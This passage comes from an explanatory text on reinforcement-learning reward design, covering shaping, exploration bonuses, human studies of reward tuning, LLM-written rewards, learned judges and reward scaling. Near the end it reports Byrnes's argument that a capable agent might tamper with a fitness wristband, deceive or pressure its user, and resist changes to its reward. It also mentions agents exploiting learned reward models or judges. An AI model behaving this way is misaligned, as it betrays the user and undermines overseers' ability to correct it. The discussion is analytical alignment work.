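| Walk to the goal | 0.90 | 1.85 | 1.90 |
| Shuttle for ever | 0 | 2.63 | 1.00 |

Shaping has added exactly 1 to both returns, so the return for finishing is still 0.9 higher, as it was without any bonus. This requires the γ in the formula. If the designer instead subtracted 0.5 for each step back, shuttling would still have a return of 0.26, because each penalty comes one step after the bonus and is discounted more.

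*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any added reward that is not potential-based can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. Such a bonus may still be harmless in a particular environment, but the designer has to know enough about that environment to check.

The guarantee is only that shaping preserves the optimal policy for the original reward, so if that reward was wrong, the shaped one is wrong in the same way. It also depends on how episodes end. If a time limit stops the agent in a state with a non-zero potential, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) doesn't vanish, and the agent has some incentive to be in a high-potential state when time runs out.

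Shaping with a potential is also not guaranteed to speed up learning. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several algorithms, it leads to the same updates as starting the agent's Q-values from that potential. The potential is in effect a first guess at the values, and the agent has to unlearn a bad guess. The ideal potential would be the true value of each state. Every correct step would then earn zero in total and every mistake would immediately earn a negative reward, but a designer who knew those values would already have solved the task. Rougher guesses can still be useful. Ng and colleagues cut learning time substantially with potentials based on distances and subgoals.

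Even so, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* observes that most successes in robot learning have used simpler bonuses without the guarantee. One likely reason is that robot designers often want to change the optimal policy. They penalize jerky movement because they want smooth movement, not to help the robot reach the goal faster, and a method that leaves the optimal policy unchanged can't express that preference.

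### Paying the agent to explore

A potential based on distance requires the designer to know where the goal is. An exploration bonus needs less knowledge, because it rewards the agent for trying things it has rarely tried. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook advises designers to use rewards to tell the agent what to achieve and not how. But as Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, point out, the same textbook adds an exploration bonus to the reward of one of its own agents, Dyna-Q+:

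r + κ√τ

Here τ is the number of steps since the agent last tried an action in a given state, and κ (kappa) sets the size of the bonus. With κ at 0.01, an action the agent has neglected for 10,000 steps carries a bonus of 1. The bonus is helpful if a blocked path may have opened since then. In an environment that never changes, it makes the agent keep rechecking what it already knows.

An agent that sees pixels can't keep such a count for each state, just as it can't keep a table of Q-values. Random network distillation, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2018, estimates novelty with two neural networks. The first has random weights that never change and turns each observation into a list of numbers. The second learns to predict those numbers, training on the observations the agent has collected. The bonus is the second network's prediction error, which is large on unfamiliar screens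 and shrinks as they become familiar.

Because that bonus fades over training, an agent may no longer be rewarded for crossing familiar rooms to reach an unexplored one. Never Give Up, a DeepMind agent from 2020, adds a second bonus for observations unlike those it has stored during the current episode. It empties the store when the next episode begins, so a familiar room can earn the bonus again, once per episode. The agent compares observations using features it has learned by predicting which action led from one observation to the next. These features emphasize things its actions can affect over, say, flickering scenery.

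Novelty depends on what the agent has already seen as well as on the current state, so the cancellation above doesn't apply, and the agent can end up pursuing the bonus instead of the task. In the two-cell corridor, suppose every step earns a novelty bonus of 0.2. Finishing is worth 1.28, including the bonus for two steps, but wandering is worth 2.0 for as long as the novelty lasts. Never Give Up addresses this by training a family of policies in one network, each with a different weight on the bonus. One weight is zero, so one policy always pursues only the game's reward, and it can learn from the experience that the other policies collect.

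Bonuses for subtasks can also lead an agent to learn the subtask instead of the whole task. In the basketball task, Lee and colleagues found that a reward for catching the ball kept the humanoid from exploring how to throw it.

### Tuning a reward by trial and error

In practice, people usually write a reward, train an agent, look at the result and adjust the reward, rather than derive it from a formula. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 experts had designed their latest reward by this kind of trial and error. Booth and colleagues also studied how this process affects the reward, using a version of the hungry and thirsty animal with episodes of 200 steps.

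They first tested 5,196 rewards by computer, training ten Q-learning agents on each one and counting the steps on which the animal was fed. When they changed a single setting and ranked the rewards again, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one. The rank correlation between discount factors of γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. One reward gave −1 in every state except the best, which got 0.1. In 1,000 further runs, agents trained on this reward averaged between 87,000 and 102,000 fed steps over training at γ = 0.8, but between 5,000 and 20,000 at γ = 0.99.

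The choice of algorithm mattered as well. For 107 rewards that people had written, most pairs of algorithms gave unrelated rankings of the rewards. One reward led to 232,055 fed steps with DDQN, a variant of DQN, and 107 with A2C, a policy-gradient method. This weakens comparisons between algorithms. If researchers tune a benchmark's reward while using one algorithm, another algorithm may do worse because the reward suits it badly. The same problem affects tests in which researchers remove one component of an agent to see whether it mattered.

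For the second part, 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average. All the available algorithms could learn from the plain measure of success, yet 97% of participants added shaping. The final rewards had the intended optimal policy in 83% of cases when food and water were in adjacent corners, but in only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

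One participant explained that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and not being thirsty was better than not being hungry. The resulting reward was 1 for the best state, −1 for the worst, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry. The optimal policy under this reward is never to eat, even though the values look sensible. If an animal is at the water and the food is nine steps away, walking to the food earns about 2.7, eating for ten steps earns about 10, and walking back thirsty loses 9, for a total of about 3.7 over 28 steps. Staying at the water and drinking for 28 steps earns 8.4.

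Booth and colleagues attribute most such errors to this way of thinking. At some point in the session, 83% of participants judged how good each state was in itself, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

They also report that 68% of participants overfitted, meaning that they rejected a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This figure covers the 22 people who had tried several rewards and whose final one worked in the easy layout. "Clearly better" meant a gain of 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 episodes, or four steps in an episode of 200, so some of these cases may be minor. But one participant passed over a reward that led to 138,092 fed steps with DDQN and submitted one that led to 1,031. The finding about invalid rewards is stronger, because it depends only on what the optimal policy would do. It comes from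 one small environment, but writing a reward for a simple grid ought to be easier than writing one for a robot.

### Can one number express any goal?

The reward hypothesis implies that a good reward always exists, even if it is hard to find. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and colleagues, 2021) goes further and proposes that intelligence can be understood as serving to maximise reward. One of its examples is an agent that gets 1 point for every round pebble it collects. To maximise its score, the agent might have to recognise pebbles, understand tides, use tools, persuade people to help and even found a company. The example illustrates how abilities could arise from pursuing a reward, but it doesn't help designers choose a reward for something they actually want.

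Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (*Scalar reward is not enough*, 2021) reply that the pebble collector looks a lot like the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. They object mainly to representing reward as a single number. Animals balance hunger, thirst, pain and company, and no signal in the brain appears to combine these using fixed weights. Silver and colleagues had argued that one reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives, but Vamplew and colleagues answer that some reasonable compromises are not optimal under any weights.

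For example, suppose one plan scores 10 for safety and 0 for speed, a second scores 0 for safety and 10 for speed, and a third scores 4 for both. A designer may well want the third plan, but a weighted sum will never select it. If the weights add up to 1, the third plan gets 4 and at least one of the others gets 5 or more. A different single-number reward, equal to the lower of the two scores and given at the end of the episode, would select the third plan.

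Vamplew and colleagues also give practical reasons for keeping objectives separate. An agent that learns about safety and speed separately can adapt quickly when people change their priorities, and it can report which trade-off it made. They accept that an agent with a single reward might develop these abilities on its own, as animals did through evolution, but think building them in is more practical. That seems right as engineering advice, whether or not their theory is correct.

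Abel and colleagues prove that Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action, cannot express some tasks. One such task is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state is the agent's position. Always going east is acceptable, and so is always going north, but zigzagging is not. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains that, under a Markov reward, a policy that mixes the actions of two optimal policies must also be optimal. If east and north are both optimal in every cell, the agent can alternate between them without losing reward. For the same reason, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

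A smaller example has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) discusses this case and examines what several rewards can express together. Two rewards would be enough here, one counting uses of the first action and the other counting uses of the second, with the requirement that neither total be zero.

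Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in environments with a handful of states. In almost every condition they tried, some sets had no matching reward. The share with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The researchers also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a small, fully known environment or reports that none exists. For general-purpose agents, a more important result is that there may be no single reward that expresses a task in several environments, even when a separate reward for each would work.

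The obvious reply is to give the agent a memory. If the state includes the previous move, a penalty for changing direction expresses the first task perfectly. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out in general when a suitable reward exists. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, including gambles between histories, and prove that a Markov reward can represent it exactly when five conditions hold:

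- Completeness: for any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: preferences don't go round in circles.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a coin flip between A and C is better than the same coin flip between B and C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same first step before two histories can shrink the preference between them by a factor γ, but can't reverse it.

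The first four conditions come from the theory of rational choice. Together they guarantee that every complete history can be assigned a number, and the reward for each step can be the change in that number. But such a reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. The fifth condition removes this dependence. The goal "always move in the same direction" violates it, because a step east is better after a step east but worse after a step north. Bowling and colleagues have also formalised the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Their result is more general than the usual setting with one fixed discount factor γ, because it allows the factor to vary from step to step.

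The theorem also allows the reward to depend on things the designer sees and the agent doesn't. A grader that reads the whole record of a language-model agent's work can easily reward "never change direction", but the agent still needs enough memory to learn what the reward depends on.

Memory also lets a reward express some preferences about risk. In an example based on one from Bowling and colleagues, a coin flip gives the agent 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. A designer who strongly dislikes variation will want the agent to choose the opposite of what the coin gave, so that the total is always 1. A reward can express this preference if the state records the coin flip.

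Limits on averages are harder to express as a reward. Suppose a delivery robot should carry as many parcels as possible while keeping its average energy use within a budget. Plan A delivers one parcel and uses exactly the budget. Plan B delivers two but goes one unit over, so the designer prefers A. Plan C delivers nothing and uses one unit less than the budget. Now suppose the robot flips a coin each day to choose between C and one of the other plans. Mixing B with C delivers an average of one parcel a day and meets the budget, while mixing A with C delivers only half a parcel. The designer now prefers the mix with B, which violates independence. An average energy budget is not irrational, so requiring independence excludes some sensible goals.

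The continuity axiom rules out strict priorities, such as comparing plans on speed only when they are equally safe. A designer can approximate a strict priority on safety with a very large penalty for accidents. But for any finite penalty, there is a probability of an accident so small that the agent should accept that risk to save a minute.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, have doubts about completeness because people may have no settled view on how much justice is worth how much happiness, which is different from being indifferent. A follow-up, *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), accepts the theorem but argues that open-ended evolution is directed towards goals in a way that the reward hypothesis was never meant to describe. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan would keep rewards, but they ask designers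 to know what the five conditions commit them to and to consider other ways of stating goals, such as constraints or logical formulas like those in SpecRLBench. A designer who hasn't decided how much delay is worth how much risk of injury must still put numbers in the reward, and those numbers set an exchange rate that the agent trains on.

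## Taking rewards from people and from other models

Even trained people often get the reward for a simple grid world wrong, and a general-purpose agent may need hundreds of rewards. If each took a working day to write and test, the 200 tasks in MMBench would take most of a year. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* that a hand-written robot reward needs its own success condition and bonuses for every task, so the effort grows with each task a general agent adds. In some environments, the reward code also can't get the information it needs. Commercial games rarely expose the positions of their objects, and a real kitchen has no such data to expose, so a programmer has no simple way to write "give a reward of 1 when the cup is on the shelf".

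The three main ways to get a reward from people or other models are to fit one to people's comparisons of the agent's behavior, have a language model write the reward code, or have a model watch the agent and score it.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two attempts is better than to give either one a number. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) turned such judgements into a reward. The agent's reward is the output of a second neural network, the reward model. From time to time, a person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. The program adjusts the reward model to fit the person's choices, the agent trains on the adjusted rewards, and its new behaviour supplies the next clips.

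The fitting step uses the Bradley-Terry model, an old formula for ranking things from pairwise contests. If R_A and R_B are the predicted rewards added up over clips A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / [exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)] = 1 / [1 + exp(R_B − R_A)]

If the totals are 2.0 for A and 1.2 for B, the model gives A a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−0.8), or about 69%. If the person picks A, training raises R_A and lowers R_B a little. If the person picks B, training lowers R_A and raises R_B, and the adjustment is more than twice as large because the model gave B a probability of only about 31%.

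The probability depends only on the difference between the totals, so adding 10 to both leaves it at 69%. Comparing clips of equal length therefore can't show whether an ordinary step should earn slightly more or slightly less than zero. In the pit example from the previous section, that choice determined whether the agent walked to the goal or ended the episode. The designers have to make it some other way, for instance by shifting the rewards so that they average zero.

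In eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons per task produced agents nearly as good as those trained on the true reward. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, a one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips without a hand-written reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. In the racing game Enduro, the agent did better than the same algorithm trained on the score, because random exploration rarely leads to overtaking and people gave credit for getting closer to it. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

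Even at 700 comparisons per task, a benchmark of MMBench's size would need 140,000. Developers of language models reduce the number of comparisons by training one reward model to cover many kinds of request. A vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images or video, could also make the comparisons in place of people.

### Having a language model write the code

A language model can also take over the trial and error by which people tune a reward. Ma, Liang and colleagues automated this process in *Eureka* (2023):

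1. The language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and writes 16 candidate rewards.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains an agent on each candidate.
3. The program scores each agent with a separate measure of success, the F of the reward design problem.
4. The language model receives the best reward, along with statistics on how each of its terms changed during training, and writes 16 revisions.

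Five rounds take 80 training runs. On 29 simulated robot tasks, Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts in 83% of cases.

Statistics can't show how a robot succeeded. Lee and colleagues found that a humanoid trained on Eureka's reward delivered its package by throwing it, although the instruction was to push it. In their own system, Reward Design Agent (RDA), the vision-language model GPT-5 watches videos of each trained agent. It divides the instruction into subtasks, scores each from 0 to 1, explains what went wrong and edits the reward. When the humanoid pushed the package by leaning on it, GPT-5 multiplied the reward for moving the package by the smaller of the two hands' contact scores, so the humanoid got nothing for moving it unless both hands touched it. Averaging the scores would still have given it some reward for using one hand.

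| Source of the reward | Tabletop: success | Tabletop: follows instruction | Humanoid: success | Humanoid: follows instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (dense reward) | 74% | 0.68 | 8% | 0.25 |
| Eureka | 87% | 0.87 | slightly above 42% | 0.47 |
| RDA | 90% | 0.95 | 42% | 0.70 |

The simulator measures success, but GPT-4.1, another OpenAI vision-language model, scored how well the final agents followed the instruction, using videos of them. RDA had used feedback from a similar model to improve its rewards and Eureka hadn't, so some of RDA's lead may reflect what such models rate highly. RDA also takes a lot of compute, with 40 training runs for each humanoid task. In tests on two of the tasks, cutting the number of candidates per round from eight to one reduced success from 100% to 20%.

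Some instructions are about the order of subtasks, such as "deliver a different kind of item from the last one". As with "always move in the same direction", an ordinary reward can't express this unless the state records the last delivery. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, therefore have a language model write two rewards. The high-level reward takes the previous subtask as an input and guides the choice of the next one. The low-level reward guides actions within a subtask, for example by penalizing a robot for going near a stool while it carries an egg.

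In a simulated rescue task, 69% of the agents that completed the task with two-level rewards also followed the instructions as well as possible, compared with 12.5% for ordinary rewards. However, the ordinary reward lacked information it needed. A cooking task was a fairer test, because an ordinary reward could in principle express the required chopping order, and there the figures were 93% and 10%. People who watched videos of the cooking agents gave them 4.47 out of 5 for following the order with two-level rewards and 1.70 with ordinary ones. The two-level form seems to make the code easier to write correctly as well as more expressive.

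### Does a generated reward work anywhere else?

Eureka and RDA start a new search for every task and report results on that same task. MLREF, the system of Liu and colleagues, does too, but it is designed to keep more of what the search finds. Eureka rewrites the whole reward in each round, so it can lose a useful term. MLREF keeps a pool of small reward terms, or modules, and builds each reward as a weighted sum of some of them. The weights depend partly on the language model's assessment and partly on how closely each module's reward tracked performance during training. If every new version does clearly worse than the best so far, MLREF goes back to the previous pool.

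Liu and colleagues compared MLREF with Eureka and RF-Agent, a tree-search method, on 17 simulated robot tasks, allowing each method about 80 training runs per task. They then used each final reward to train agents with five new random seeds. MLREF's average score was 25.2% higher than the better rival's on the seven tasks classed as locomotion and 6.6% higher on the ten manipulation tasks. Its lead in manipulation depends on two tasks, stacking blocks and lifting a pot with two hands. On the other eight, Eureka's average is slightly higher, at 0.744 to MLREF's 0.730. Retraining with new seeds checks that a reward wasn't just lucky in one training run, but doesn't test whether it would work in a different task.

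*GARDEN* (Urgun, 2026) tests this. For each of two games, one about cooperative cooking and one about combat, Urgun had a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, develop one reward program on three related scenarios, then froze the program and used it to train new agents on two scenarios hidden during the design. The language model could read the source code, write its own analyses of recorded play and run a few trial trainings. In one kitchen, its analysis showed that the cooks had never used the second pot in eight recorded episodes, and it wrote a reward that led the cooks to use both pots.

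On the hidden kitchens, GARDEN's reward increased the task return by 58.2% and 52.5% over the game's default reward. In the two hidden battles, it raised the win rate from 27.3% to 96.1% and from 74.6% to 83.6%. The reward from a Eureka-like version of the search also did well in the first battle, but its win rate in the second was only 70.8%, worse than the default. So a reward that helps in the scenarios used to design it can hurt performance in a related one. However, Urgun ran only one search per method, had looked at one of the hidden battles in pilot studies, and gave GARDEN 155 calls to the language model, compared with 18 for the Eureka-like search. The hidden scenarios also differed only in things like the layout and the teams, not in the rules of the game.

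*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a reward writer, rather than a reward, could transfer to a new task. The writer is a program that repeatedly edits its own code. For robot rewards, it practised only on making a four-legged robot walk forward. It then had to write a reward for getting the robot's torso as high as possible. The starting version scored 0.060, often because its code didn't run. The improved version scored 0.372, slightly more than the 0.348 for the default reward, which is based on height. The improved program's rewards usually taught the robot to jump, while rewards from a rival system often left it standing tall.

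| System | What it produces | Test beyond the design tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | One reward per task | None |
| RDA | One reward per task | None |
| MLREF | One reward per task | New random seeds on the same tasks |
| GARDEN | One reward per family of scenarios | Two hidden scenarios in each family |
| Hyperagents | A program that writes rewards | One new robot task |

### A model that watches and scores

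Reward code usually needs access to the simulator's internal state, but a vision-language model can judge an attempt from the screen alone. SIMA 2, Google DeepMind's agent for three-dimensional games, learned first from recordings of people playing and then from tasks that came with a checking program, for example one that reads the game's on-screen messages. For games without such checks, *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) adds two Gemini models. The first looks at the current situation and proposes a task that the agent can probably manage. The second watches a video of the attempt and scores it from 0 to 100, based on whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The team adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with people's preferences on a small set of recorded attempts. The agent then trains on its own scored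 attempts, and the cycle repeats.

The team tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game left out of the earlier training. The agent at first succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds, its score passed 50 on all of them, and its average exceeded that of experienced human players. But the scores came from the same Gemini judge that supplied the reward, so the agent may partly have learned what the judge scores highly. A separate test, in which people gave the agent instructions for an hour of play, is better evidence. The agent got much further through the game than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter. In worlds generated by Genie 3, practice in cities also raised the scores on most tasks in natural landscapes, though the same judge gave those scores.

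Robot researchers want judges that work for many tasks and robots. According to *Dream2Reward* (2026), RoboReward learned from robot videos relabelled with different instructions and from shortened clips, while Robometer learned from the progress shown in each frame and from comparisons of whole attempts. *RoboJev* (2026), an open model from October, outputs only success or failure, and its developers have not tested it as a reward for training.

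Liang and colleagues measured how often such judges are wrong. They collected 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks, and annotators marked when each part of a task was achieved or undone. They tested 27 judges, including general models such as GPT-6.1 Sol. The table shows how well some of these judges ranked attempts by final result (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation) and how well they noticed setbacks along the way. The general models saw frames from the whole video in order.

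| Judge | Ranking of final results | Setbacks noticed | Reported setbacks that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.70 | 24% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.65 | 24% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.60 | 20% | 69% |
| Robometer-4B | 0.47 | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.31 | 4% | 21% |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.26 | 27% | 28% |

When GPT-6.1 Sol saw only two frames at a time, it noticed more of the setbacks (36%), but only a third of its reports were right. Judges were especially poor at noticing when a robot put an object in the wrong place. Unlike a dropped cup, a cup placed neatly on the wrong shelf looks like progress to a judge that doesn't check the instruction. No judge could report that the camera had missed the decisive moment. When a video showed nothing of the task, most judges that compared pairs of frames still reported progress.

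A common test of these models does not detect such errors. It measures how closely a model's score follows elapsed time in videos of successful attempts. A score based only on elapsed time would get a perfect 1.0, and RoboReward gets 0.81 despite missing 96% of setbacks.

Liang and colleagues conclude that the best judges are good enough to choose between finished attempts or to filter training data, but none is ready to reward every step. SIMA 2's judge gives one score per attempt, which is closer to what these models do well. A judge's errors still matter more in training than in filtering, because the agent can learn whatever behaviour the judge overrates.

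### Checkable answers and rubrics

For language-model agents, the most dependable reward often comes from a program that checks the result. The program can compare the final answer to a maths problem with the known one, or run tests on a piece of code, and give 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. DeepSeek used such rules to train the reasoning model R1, released in January 2025. It avoided a learned reward model for this part of the training, partly because R1 might have learned to exploit it. Pass-or-fail rewards are as sparse as the success-only rewards of the previous section, but a trained language model often solves some problems by chance. If 4 of 16 attempts at a problem pass, training can make those four more likely, but if all 16 fail, the reward doesn't distinguish between them.

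A check can miss flaws in the work it scores. A correct answer reached by faulty reasoning still gets a reward of 1, and so does code with a bug that the tests miss. Many useful tasks, such as writing a research report or answering a health question, have no simple check.

Developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, and have a language model check an answer against each one. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) grades answers to health questions this way, using criteria written by doctors, and the same kind of rubric can provide a training reward. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for advising urgent care, 3 for asking how long the symptoms have lasted and −6 for inventing a dose. An answer that advises urgent care but invents a dose gets −1 out of a possible 8. People can see which criteria produced that score, which is much harder with a single overall grade. But an answer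 can still get full marks and be bad in a way the rubric doesn't cover.

### Rewards from measured outcomes

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that relying on human judgement limits what an agent can discover. When a person or a model grades an agent's plan before anyone has tried it, the agent can't discover a better plan that the grader fails to recognise. They propose basing rewards on what happens after the agent acts, as measured by exam results, energy use or profit, for example. A person can also provide this kind of reward by saying how a cake tasted, but even an expert can't provide it just by reading the recipe.

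Users would choose which measurements count. If someone asks for help getting fitter, a neural network might combine their heart rate, sleep and daily steps into one reward. The agent would train on that reward, and the user's feedback would adjust the network when the results were unsatisfactory. A little feedback could therefore direct a lot of learning. Silver and Sutton suggest this could also prevent a disaster like the paperclip maximiser, because signs of human concern would change the reward before the harm was done.

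The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that a sufficiently capable agent trained like this would pursue the measurements and the approval without caring about the user. It could raise the step count by tampering with the wristband, or get good feedback by deceiving or pressuring the user. Byrnes argues that adjusting the reward wouldn't reliably fix this, because the user's feedback depends on what the user knows, which the agent can influence. The agent would also have a reason to prevent changes to its current reward. People have inborn drives behind compassion and the wish to be thought well of, but Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to write a reward that would produce the equivalent in a machine.

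The closest thing to an answer is in the original proposal, where Silver and Sutton expect people to correct a bad reward step by step as problems appear. They think learning from the physical world will be slow enough to leave time for this, but they don't claim that it guarantees good behaviour. Gradual correction seems reasonable while people can catch the agent's mistakes. For example, a user would soon notice if a fitness assistant recorded 20,000 steps while they were asleep. But the argument gets weaker as agents get better at predicting what people will notice, and Byrnes is worried about those more capable agents.

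## Putting the rewards of different tasks on one scale

A general-purpose agent has to train on rewards from many tasks, and these rewards are rarely in the same units. Sullivan, Huang and colleagues note in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) that the highest possible scores in Atari games range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. A table of Q-values can handle such differences in scale. In the three-cell corridor, a reward of 1000 at the exit instead of 1 would multiply every entry by 1000 and leave the agent's choices the same. A neural network is more sensitive to the scale of its rewards.

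Suppose one network learns task A, which pays 1 per success, and task B, which pays 1000. Training with squared error minimises ½(G − v)², where G is the return and v is the network's estimate of it. Each update changes the weights in proportion to

(G − v) × ∇v

where ∇v measures how strongly the estimate responds to each weight. If both estimates start near zero, the error is about 1 in A and 1000 in B, so B pushes on the shared weights about 1000 times as hard. Where the two tasks push a weight in opposite directions, B wins until its error has shrunk to about 1 point, or 0.1% of its reward. Until then the network largely neglects A.

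Giving each task its own network removes this competition, but a learning rate that suits one reward scale can still fail at another. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested this on Catch, a simple game of catching a falling ball, where random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 1. A2C can play Catch almost perfectly, but it scored 0.002 when the rewards were 1000 times larger and also scored close to zero when they were very small.

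Designers can't easily work out the right scale in advance. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) point out that the size of the returns depends on how large the rewards are, how often they come and how well the agent currently plays. In Crazy Climber, typical returns grew by several orders of magnitude during training.

### Clipping the reward

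The simplest remedy is the clipping that DQN's designers used:

clipped reward = max(−1, min(1, r))

Clipping rewards to a maximum of 1 changes the agent's goal. Ten events worth 10 points each add up to 100 points, and five events worth 1,000 each add up to 5,000. After clipping, the totals are 10 and 5, so the agent should prefer the ten small events. If all the rewards in a game are positive whole numbers, the agent learns to score often, whatever each event is worth.

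Clipping rewards doesn't fully equalise the scale of returns across tasks. With a discount factor of 0.99, a game that gives a reward of 1 at every step has a return of 100, while one that gives a reward of 1 every thousand steps has an average return of about 0.1. Clipping also leaves small rewards, such as 0.01, unchanged.

Reward clipping works surprisingly well on Atari, probably because scoring often and scoring highly usually require similar play. Sullivan and colleagues added DreamerV3's methods for handling different scales to PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. When they removed clipping, these methods recovered most of the lost performance, but PPO with clipping was still slightly better.

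### Rescaling the targets with PopArt

PopArt divides by a running estimate of the scale instead of cutting anything off. The network predicts a normalised value n(s), and the agent converts it back to the task's own units:

v(s) = σ n(s) + μ

Here μ is a running mean of the returns and σ is their running standard deviation. The training target for n is (G − μ)/σ, which has a similar size in every task.

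The difficulty is that μ and σ keep changing, and each change would alter every value the network has already learned. Say n(s) is 2, μ is 10 and σ is 5, so the value is 20. If better play raises μ to 20 and σ to 10, the same output now means 40, although nothing about this state has changed. PopArt therefore adjusts the last layer's weights w and bias b at the same moment:

w′ = (σ/σ′) w  and  b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′

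In the example, the output n(s) drops from 2 to 0, and the value stays at 10 × 0 + 20 = 20.

PopArt leaves the best policy for each task unchanged. Hessel and colleagues also normalise the policy update, which becomes

(G − μ)/σ − n(s) = (G − v(s))/σ

The mean cancels out, leaving only division by a positive number. (Subtracting a mean from every reward would be riskier, because it would change how much the agent gains by ending an episode early, as in the pit example.) But the division shifts priorities across tasks. If the network is too small to play every game well, σ affects which games it plays badly.

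When an agent learns many tasks, PopArt needs a separate μ, σ and value output for each one. Each piece of experience must therefore be labelled with its task during training, although the agent doesn't need the label to act.

Hessel and colleagues tested this by training one network on 57 Atari games at once. They also trained on DMLab-30. Their baseline was IMPALA, a DeepMind agent in which many copies of the games feed experience to a single learner.

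| Test | Measure | IMPALA | IMPALA with PopArt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 Atari games, clipped rewards | Median human-normalised score | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| 57 Atari games, original rewards | Median human-normalised score | 0.3% | 107.0% |
| DMLab-30 | Capped mean | 58.4% | 72.8% |

Without clipping, the baseline learned nothing in at least half of the games. A version with separate value outputs but no rescaling did slightly worse than the baseline, so the gain came from the rescaling, not the larger network. According to Hessel and colleagues, the agent with rescaling was the first single agent whose median score across the 57 games was above human level, although it could still score below that level in almost half of them. It used as many frames as 57 separate DQN agents, but that count covers only one of the 24 copies that they trained in parallel to tune the settings.

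### Compressing the values

R2D2 and Agent57, two later DeepMind agents, learn values on a compressed scale:

h(x) = sign(x) (√(|x| + 1) − 1) + 0.001x

This turns 1000 into 31.6 and 1 into 0.415, so a ratio of 1000 shrinks to 76. DreamerV3 uses a logarithm, which compresses more strongly:

symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1)

Symlog turns 1000 into 6.91 and 1 into 0.69, a ratio of about 10. It hardly changes numbers near zero, and unlike an ordinary logarithm it also works for negative values. Neither formula needs running statistics or task labels.

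These agents convert the next state's value back to ordinary units, add the reward, and then compress the total. Compressing each reward separately would change the goal, as clipping does. Twenty rewards of 10 would then add up to 48, more than the 34.5 for five rewards of 1000.

Compressing values can still change the agent's choices when outcomes are random. Training with squared error makes the network predict the average of its targets, and here the targets are logarithms. For a coin flip between 0 and 1000, the average of the logarithms is 3.45, which converts back to 31. The agent would therefore choose a guaranteed 100 over the coin flip, which is worth 500 on average.

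| Method | Value of the coin flip | Value of a certain 100 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scaling, or PopArt | 500 | 100 | Coin flip |
| Clipping | 0.5 | 1 | Certain 100 |
| Square-root transform h | 273 | 100 | Coin flip |
| Symlog with squared error | 31 | 100 | Certain 100 |
| DreamerV3's two-hot method | 500 | 100 | Coin flip |

If every action has a certain outcome, both transforms leave the best policy unchanged.

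### Predicting a value by classification

DreamerV3 avoids the coin-flip problem by predicting probabilities instead of a single number. Its network assigns a probability to each of a series of bins, which stand for different returns. The value is the average of these returns, weighted by their probabilities. The bins range from about −485 million to 485 million and are spaced more closely near zero.

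A target usually falls between two bins, so a two-hot target splits the weight between them. If neighbouring bins are at 200 and 300, a return of 225 puts 0.75 on the first and 0.25 on the second, and the weighted average is exactly 225. For the coin flip, half of the probability goes to 0 and half to around 1000, which gives the correct 500 if the bins are converted back to the original scale before averaging. Disco103, the machine-discovered learning rule that Luo studied, averages on the compressed scale before converting back. With the square-root formula, this would again value the coin flip at 273.

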